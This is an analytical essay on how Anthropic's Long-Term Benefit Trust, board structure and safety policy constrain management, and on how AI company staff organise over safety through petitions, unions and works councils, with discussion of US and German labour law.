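The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic but can elect most of its directors. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they chose a different check on their own company from the one OpenAI had. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. Israel said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening at Anthropic too.

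### How the trust elects directors

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account, explains that this stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The stock pays no dividends, and the trustees can't sell it.

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim is to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation. The trustees may therefore consider profit even on a safety question, while OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on such questions.

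At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The last step would come in May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Anthropic raised far more than that well before the deadline. The board later grew to seven, and the number of directors the trust could elect rose to four.

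Under the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The fourth director can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most of the board seats, and that it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

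Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore needs three other founders to vote with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders.

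### The trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic, which gives executives some influence over the choice. But unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a trustee who gives unwelcome advice doesn't need the chief executive's approval to stay on.

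By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined in January and was still a trustee when Bernanke arrived in July, but he was no longer listed in October.

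Unlike Christiano, none of these four made their career in AI safety research. Bernanke is well placed to judge how AI might affect the economy, and Fontaine how it might affect national security. But they would probably need help to notice that a safety report had left out an important test. Anthropic's researchers could provide it, but they have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives the trust a modest sum for expenses, probably too little to pay for a staff of investigators.

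The trust has a right to very little information. Its stock entitles it to notice of actions that could significantly change the company. The charter that Fried and Reiter examined gave it five days' notice of certain major transactions and no power to block them. The trust could call the directors in that time, but five days is too short to study a merger. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can veto some such transactions.

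### What the trust has done so far

In April 2026, the directors in the trust's four seats were Daniela Amodei; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The seventh director, Yasmin Razavi, represented investors.

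One of the directors the trust chose was Anthropic's president, who is also the chief executive's sister. Her presence may help the board understand the company, but in a dispute between the trustees and management she would be both the trust's appointee and a member of management. The other three had run large companies, which is useful experience for supervising a chief executive, but none of them is known for safety research.

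The trust also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks and the effects of AI on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. There is no publicly known case in which it opposed management or removed a director. The trustees give their advice in private, and Anthropic has little reason to publish advice it rejects, so outsiders can't easily tell from the lack of a public clash whether the trustees have quietly changed decisions or never tried to.

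### The shareholders' override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it reversible. The company expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the other stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that the company will have learned more by then and the stakes will be higher.

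In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all helped design the trust, describe this provision as a failsafe that protects stockholders. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic hadn't published the percentages required to use it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether two or three large investors could do so together.

The listing may have changed who can use the override, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now do so together. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a new Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which has no economic value but carries votes on limited matters. If one of those matters is the trust's future, Anthropic's staff have a formal say in whether the company's main outside check survives. Employees of AI companies seldom have such a decision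 right, but it would belong to the whole staff, most of whom don't work on safety.

### How a clash would run

Suppose the trustees believe that a model Anthropic plans to release next month would help amateurs make a biological weapon, but the executives have seen the same test results and think the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees would start by advising the board and management to wait. If that failed, they would have to work through the directors, because they could not order a delay or dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust would not be able to remove any employee, even once it had its full powers.

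The trustees could replace the directors in their three unconditional seats with people who shared their view. If the three directors elected by shareholders backed management, the seventh director would break the tie. The trust can't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. If the seventh director also backed management, the release would go ahead by four votes to three.

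Before the listing, four of the seven directors' votes might not have been enough to decide every matter. The charter allowed certain matters to require either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the votes of at least 61% of directors, and four out of seven is only 57%. Those matters were listed in a private agreement with investors, so Fried and Reiter couldn't tell how much power the rule took away from the trust's directors.

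If the trust won the board vote, management's allies could turn to the override. Suppose the override required 75% of the votes (an invented figure) and the founders' 50.1% counted in full. If the founders supported the trust, the override would fail, because everyone else together would have only 49.9%. If the founders opposed the trust, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the remaining votes, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would look to employees for support. Either way, the founders' votes matter most, so the trust's position depends heavily on the people it is supposed to hold to the mission.

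The staff could also affect the result without voting. Anthropic's researchers hold valuable shares and could easily find other jobs, which makes them what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders. A threat to leave might frighten the trust's directors as much as a similar threat frightened OpenAI's.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually worry that bodies like the trust will give way to investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue that such bodies can also do too much. They describe the trustees as "agents without principals", people who act for society but answer only to themselves. A company can't easily pay trustees for results, because nobody can measure progress on such a broad mission. Trustees with enough power might therefore hurt both investors and the mission.

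The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and, as part of the deal, agreed to a separate board with a majority of independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought the licensee's sales conflicted with the brand's values.

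Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter think the same happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors nearly destroyed the company by dismissing Altman. He returned within days, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. By their count, only three companies have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, and Anthropic is the third. They suggest Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because its shareholders can get rid of the trust.

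They also answer the argument that foundations control successful companies in Denmark. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk needs the company's profits to pay for its medical research and charity, so it mostly wants what investors want, whereas the trust has no such stake in Anthropic's success.

Two failures are not much evidence for a general rule, and the second doesn't fit it well. Testimony in the Musk trial suggests that OpenAI's directors acted largely because they couldn't trust what Altman told them. A board with no social mission might have dismissed a chief executive for the same reason. Fried also discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. Still, Ben & Jerry's illustrates how a body can have a real power and use it badly, especially when it can't predict how others will respond.

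### Guardians who do too little

Critics worry about the same clause. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the trust is meant to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that the agreement could leave it too weak to do so even if nobody who wrote it meant to sabotage it. Another commentary, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reviewed the company's charter before the listing and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably lay in a separate trust agreement, which wasn't public.

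The agreement lets some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust, but this may give investors less control than the word suggests. A later version of the commentary reports advice, which the writer had not confirmed, that such a provision is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules.

Fried and Reiter largely accept the critics' point, writing that the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They reply that shareholders probably wouldn't use it when humanity was really in danger, or would hold back for fear of public anger or government action. They expect shareholders to use the override mainly against trustees who were plainly being unreasonable.

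This works best when everyone can see the danger, but a trust is most useful when the danger is uncertain. A trustee may have good reason to delay a model by six months if there is a 3% chance that it will enable an attack. A fund manager who would lose a tenth of the investment during the delay may find the same risk acceptable and call the trustee unreasonable. The trustees know this, so the override could influence their decisions even if no one uses it.

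According to Head Topics, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. No such test has happened in public yet.

### What the trust doesn't reach

Both sides of this argument focus on the top of the company. A safety researcher whose manager refuses computing power for an experiment can't appeal to the trust. The trustees could in theory replace directors until the board chose a chief executive who would allocate more, but nobody would do that over one experiment. The same is true of a blocked paper or a dismissal. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

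The board has a safety and risk committee, which at the time of the October filing consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. It is closer to the research than the trust is, but both of its members have careers elsewhere and must rely on what the company tells them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model abilities. The version adopted in October 2024 put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for it to go ahead. The officer also had to make sure the safety work had enough resources. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its seven founders. Kaplan had the expertise and authority to do the job, but he was part of the management whose decisions the policy was supposed to limit.

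Under the same version, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to a director. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

This channel would work well for a researcher who found that a team had skipped a required test, because skipping it would violate the policy. It would be much less useful to a researcher whose manager had cancelled a project or refused to publish a result, since neither decision would necessarily violate the policy.

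Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these details may have changed. In February 2026 it loosened a commitment to pause work on a dangerous model, saying it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. The trust didn't prevent the change, though the trustees may have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little.

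California's SB 53 requires large developers, whatever their own policies, to let covered safety staff report serious dangers anonymously and to give whoever files a report monthly updates. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses one of them. At Anthropic, this gives a researcher a legal route to directors whom the trust elected, though the law doesn't require anyone to tell the trustees.

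### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. They opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The new public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so the listing gave them little direct control over safety decisions.

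The founders' control can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back their special share without payment after a further 450 days. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover harder. The trust may therefore matter more in 20 years than it does now, when the founders can counter it.

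Until then, the listing probably affects safety research more through money than through votes. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a paper that lowered the share price by 1% would cost them about $1.5 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth weakens the selfish motive to protect the price, but a founder who expects the money to save lives also has an altruistic one.

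Employees face a smaller version of the same problem. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A researcher with $5 million in shares could have sold $500,000 worth on the first day, but might have to hold the other $4.5 million for up to six months, during which bad news could lower its value. If that researcher also has a vote on the trust's future, the same 1% fall would cost them $45,000, much less than they might lose if the trustees halted the company's best-selling model.

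## Petitions, unions and works councils: staff organising over safety

Few employees of AI companies have a formal say in how their employer operates, so in 2026 many of them tried to gain influence by acting together. A company would find it much harder to dismiss 200 researchers at once than to dismiss one. Most of this organising was about the pace of AI development, politics or military contracts, and little of it sought protection for safety research itself.

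### A statement that executives could sign

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One purpose would be to verify that rivals were slowing down too, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

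The statement doesn't ask for any company to slow down now or for staff to get new powers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Andrew Trask counted the signatures that evening and compared them with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees on LinkedIn |
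|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and they are weak evidence of opposition, because many employees may not have seen the statement before it came out. More people signed later.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

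The executives' names gave the statement weight in Washington, but they also make it poor evidence that staff can restrain executives. An Anthropic researcher took little risk by signing something Amodei had signed too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish "common knowledge", and that was probably the statement's main effect inside the companies. Employees who had worried privately could now see how many colleagues shared the worry.

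Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement was too soft about the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but thought that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

### Coxon's resignation

Some weeks later the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues had been saying much the same in private, and one Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed what to do in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development.

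The executives responded within days. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it.

The staff may have hastened these statements, but the executives had their own reasons. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and the Hugging Face attack had caused widespread alarm. An executive also risks little by promising to slow down if competitors do the same. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed on a slowdown among themselves.

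In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition, which began as an informal project, supports employees who want to organise so that they can collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". It is not a recognised union and has no decision rights at any company.

### How OpenAI's president backed down

OpenAI employees had a clearer success with their company's president, Greg Brockman, who backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. He and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount again in early 2026. Brockman called the donation personal, but employees criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation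 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that on June 1 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of the company's blog post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. In the post, OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for them.

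Some employees kept up the pressure in July, when they said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Brockman's own message is good evidence that the staff influenced him. But by the end of March he had already missed the date for the second donation, so he may have been hesitating before the argument peaked. The concession also cost OpenAI nothing and saved Brockman $25 million, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that the company's post didn't mention that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had helped establish the group.

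### The union drive at DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London have gone furthest towards a formal organisation. Their campaign began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and Google's deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 strengthened it. *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), published by the Communication Workers Union (CWU), reports that DeepMind employees who belonged to the union voted by 98% that spring to seek recognition. The vote covered only the union's members, so it doesn't show what most of the London staff wanted.

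The organisers want Google to restore the pledge, end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. An employee told The National that Google had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). If talks failed too, the employee said, staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

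In May, DeepMind declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, voluntarily, but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had not taken place by December 1.

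According to the British government's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, the committee can accept the unions' application only if at least 10% of the workers in the proposed group are members. If more than half are members, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise a majority of those who vote decides, so if 500 people in a group of 1,200 voted, 251 votes would be enough. A union that loses must wait three years to try again.

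Winning would give the unions a legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but none of the organisers' main demands concerns these subjects. DeepMind has made this argument itself, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). DeepMind is right about what the law requires, but Google could agree to discuss more.

A strike could put pressure on Google to do so. But British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. A demand that staff get a right in their employment contracts to refuse military projects would fit that definition fairly well, but a demand that Google cancel a government contract would fit badly, because that contract isn't a term of anyone's employment.

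It is also unclear how many safety researchers the union would represent. Bot Mutiny, summarising a report in WIRED, describes the group as about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200.

Publicity has already led Google to consider a contract change, which bargaining has not done. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in the union effort, resigned over military work and published DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Google is now looking at changing the clause in both existing and new contracts, Steinhorn reports. Of everything the campaign has touched, changing this clause would probably help safety researchers most, because it limits what they can say in public.

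Google has been more accommodating to another union in Britain, Prospect. In November it agreed to let Prospect hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees, but the deal doesn't cover DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it signed the deal to comply with new employment law. Access lets a union recruit members but doesn't oblige the company to negotiate with it.

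### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander explained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how AI researchers who worry about safety and plan to stay in their jobs could organise. He left open whether they should stay or quit, and also advised those who would rather resign or blow the whistle. His main argument for organising was that an AI company, unlike a coffee chain with striking baristas, can't easily replace a dozen of its best researchers, so it will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it to.

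The scarcity of their skills has given AI staff influence before, most obviously when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. According to the commentary, that number had grown, and standout researchers received $5 million or more a year.

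Alexander thinks a group could use this influence to demand figures on computing power, defend colleagues from unfair dismissal and hold the company to its promises. Holding the company to its promises could also help executives, because a chief executive who promises a safety team a fifth of the company's chips is more believable if organised staff will check the numbers and protest when the chips don't arrive. Aghion and colleagues point out that a company's owner can promise research freedom and later change course, a weakness that such a group would address.

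### What American labour law protects

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", which is joint action by employees over working conditions, even if they have no recognised union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had broken the law by dismissing seven machinists who had no union and had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

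However, the Act excludes supervisors, who have authority over other employees, and courts have also excluded managers. Many of the best-known signers of the July statement are supervisors or managers, and a senior researcher who runs a team of six may also be one. The people hardest for a company to replace may therefore have the least legal protection.

The subject of the protest also matters. Alexander reasonably argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including the size of safety teams and the prospect that AI will take over researchers' jobs. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who distributed a newsletter about minimum wages and a state labour law, because employees can also seek to improve their position through politics. But it said that the connection between such activity and their interests as employees can become too remote for protection.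 The July statement might fail that test, since it discusses control over AI systems and never mentions anyone's job.

Criticising the company's product is riskier. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians handed out leaflets during a pay dispute that attacked their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Researchers who publicly called their employer's new model dangerous, without connecting the criticism to their working conditions, could be in a similar position.

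American law generally protects workers who stop work entirely, but not those who refuse part of the job while still being paid. Alexander imagines OpenAI researchers jointly refusing to build a looped transformer, a design that does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. If they kept working on their other projects, OpenAI could probably dismiss them. To be protected, they would have to strike over a workplace issue and stop all work. Even then, the company could hire permanent replacements, and the strikers would have to wait for a suitable vacancy before returning.

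Alexander concedes much of this, but replies that legal protection matters little because dismissing dozens of star researchers would be a disaster for the company. That is probably true, but dismissing three safety researchers would do much less damage, as OpenAI showed in October. The usual remedy for an unlawful dismissal is reinstatement with back pay, often after years of litigation, and a company racing its rivals might not be deterred by that.

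### Agreements across companies

The most ambitious part of Alexander's proposal would connect staff at rival companies. Suppose Altman tells OpenAI's researchers that they must build the looped transformer or Anthropic will build it first. They ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if ordered to build it. If Anthropic's researchers say yes, neither company has to fear the other overtaking it. Alexander argues that workers can make such a deal more safely than executives because unions get less scrutiny under antitrust law.

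Antitrust law bans competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would be safer. AI companies therefore have some reason to worry about agreeing to slow down, although a narrow agreement on safety standards would be easier to defend than a general halt.

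Workers have an exemption from US antitrust law. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that it protects a union that acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside labour. An agreement among researchers to strike over job losses from automation might qualify. An agreement about a model's internal design would have a weaker claim, because the exemption exists to let workers improve their wages and conditions.

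Help from executives would increase the legal risk. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that an electricians' union lost its antitrust exemption by helping businesses to restrain trade. The union had joined with manufacturers and contractors in New York to keep out competitors' equipment. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal that they could not lawfully make themselves, a court could take a similar view. Alexander acknowledges that his example "may straddle the border of legality", especially if it looks like "a nod-and-wink deal".

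He also expects any sanctions to be weak. That is doubtful under antitrust law, which lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses and the government bring criminal charges. Prosecutors might well hesitate to charge researchers for trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the companies' lawyers would still tell them not to take part.

Secrecy may be a bigger practical obstacle than antitrust law. OpenAI's researchers can't ask Anthropic's staff to refuse a design without revealing that OpenAI is considering it. Labour law lets employees discuss their working conditions with outsiders but not share trade secrets, and the October dismissals at OpenAI show the risk. A pact could avoid disclosing a lab's plans by covering a class of hard-to-monitor designs that researchers have already described in public.

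The pact would also not cover other companies. Alexander notes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, but hopes that a deal between two leading companies would give governments a starting point.

### Two legal obstacles to a staff council

Alexander suggests that employees who find the word "union" too hostile could call their group a research council. The name makes no legal difference in the United States, but who sets up the council matters a great deal.

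In 1989 workers at Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Indiana, protested against changes to their pay and attendance bonuses. The company responded by creating five committees of employees and managers to discuss subjects such as absenteeism, pay and smoking. It decided what each committee would cover and paid the members for their time. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the 1935 National Labor Relations Act, ruled the committees unlawful. The Act bans employers from dominating or funding a "labor organization", which it defines to include any employee committee that deals with the employer over pay, grievances or working conditions.

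Congress wrote the ban because companies in the 1930s had set up company-controlled unions to keep out independent ones. Electromation had to dissolve its committees even though it may well have meant to solve the problem.

An AI company could break this rule by creating an elected safety council that advises management on workloads and dismissals. A council that discussed only research methods and publication would be less likely to break it, since these are not obviously conditions of work. But it couldn't take up a colleague's dismissal, which may be when researchers need it most.

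A council with power to decide would also be legally safer for the company than one that only advises. The board usually finds "dealing with" the employer when a committee makes proposals and management responds. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), it allowed employee committees at a Texas can factory because the company had delegated decisions to them, including some on safety and discipline. A panel of researchers that gave final rulings on dismissals might be lawful for the same reason.

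The second obstacle is that members of a staff body with real power may count as managers. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the university's professors were managers because they decided which courses to offer, how to teach them and which students to admit, and their recommendations on hiring and tenure usually prevailed. The university therefore didn't have to bargain with their union. The Act's protection for concerted activity also excludes managers, so such professors have no claim under it if their employer punishes them for a joint protest.

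Under the ruling, a researcher who uses professional judgement on their own experiments is still an employee. Since 2014, the labour board has decided whether professors are managers by asking whether they actually control the university's central policies. If a company's safety staff elected ten colleagues to decide on projects and publications, those ten might count as managers and lose their protection, while the others kept theirs. If the whole department voted on these decisions, everyone in it might lose protection.

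Professors can tolerate *Yeshiva* because tenure gives them contractual protection. AI researchers have no tenure, so if they gained authority over research, they could lose the legal protection that had made it safer to ask for that authority.

### Works councils and board seats in Germany

German law requires employers to pay for works councils and give members time off for council work, whereas American law makes employers avoid this kind of body. Employees can elect a council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, although most eligible workplaces don't have one. An employer can generally dismiss a council member only for serious misconduct, and even then needs the approval of the council or a court.

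The council's rights vary by subject.

| Subject | What the works council can do |
|---|---|
| Working hours and software that monitors staff | Withhold consent, after which a panel with a neutral chair settles the dispute |
| Hiring and transfers in larger companies | Refuse consent on grounds listed in the law |
| Dismissals | Hear the reasons first and object, but usually not stop the dismissal |
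| Major closures and reorganisations | Negotiate over the plan and secure compensation for staff |
| Products, investment and research budgets | Receive information and give a view |

The German rule on dismissals would have helped in some of the American cases. An employer must give the works council its reasons before dismissing anyone the council represents, and a dismissal without this step is void. Under that rule, elected colleagues would have heard the accusations against OpenAI's three researchers before the company dismissed them. OpenAI could still have gone ahead, and the researchers would then have had to go to court.

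The council is weakest on the decisions that matter most to safety research. It can't make a company publish a paper, give a team more chips or delay a model's release. It also represents all staff at a workplace except senior executives, so safety researchers would usually be a small minority of its voters.

German employees also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's top managers. They elect a third of the members in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees in Germany, and half in larger ones. Shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair breaks ties, so employees can't outvote united shareholders even with half the seats.

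In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found no effect of these seats on wages, and companies with employee directors invested, if anything, more, although investors might expect the seats to raise wages and deter investment. The study used a change in German law under which small stock corporations founded after August 1994 no longer had to give employees a third of the board, while those founded earlier still did. It compared companies founded just before and just after the change, which should otherwise have been similar.

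In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence on board seats and works councils and found zero or small positive effects on companies and workers. One explanation they offer is that codetermination laws give workers little real authority. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer reached a similar result for Finland in *Voice at Work* (2021), where a right to representation slightly raised productivity but didn't make employees less likely to quit.

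These findings weaken the objection that staff representation would ruin a company, but they offer much less support for the hope that it would change what a company does. None of the studies measured whether products became safer or whether staff felt freer to report a danger. Few German workers own shares that could make them millionaires, so their representatives' behaviour may also be a poor guide to how AI researchers would vote.

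### Proposals for AI companies

The Brookings commentary suggests that AI staff should lobby for an elected representative on the company's board and for works councils that advise executives. It argues that technical staff notice flaws before their leaders do and have less reason to put the share price above everything else. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with events at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff's equity gave them a very strong reason to want their chief executive back.

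The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends giving committees of workers, drawn from as many kinds of job as possible, a say in decisions that management usually makes. But it warns that employees often lack the information they need, and that a small elite with a lot of money at stake may not act in the public interest. It therefore also proposes a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a board seat, and juries of specialists who would rate how serious a worrying test result is.

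One of its models is the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which went public in 2021 with a class of employee stock that carries ten votes a share. This gives staff real power in choosing directors, but their votes come from the same shares that make them want a higher share price. A board seat elected by staff, with one vote per employee, would weaken that connection, though most voters would still own stock.

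Neither proposal deals with *Electromation*. Under that decision, an American company would risk breaking federal law if it copied a German works council by funding one and consulting it on working conditions. An employee seat on the board looks easier to arrange, since a Delaware charter can provide for one. But a single director can't outvote the rest, and a staff-elected director still owes legal duties to the company and its shareholders.

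### What organised staff would ask for

Organised AI workers have different priorities. DeepMind's campaign is mainly about war and surveillance. Its organisers also want some assurance about layoffs enabled by automation, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*. A member of the campaign told Steinhorn that American staff seem to worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts. In February 2026, groups including the Alphabet Workers Union and the Tech Workers Coalition called for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026).

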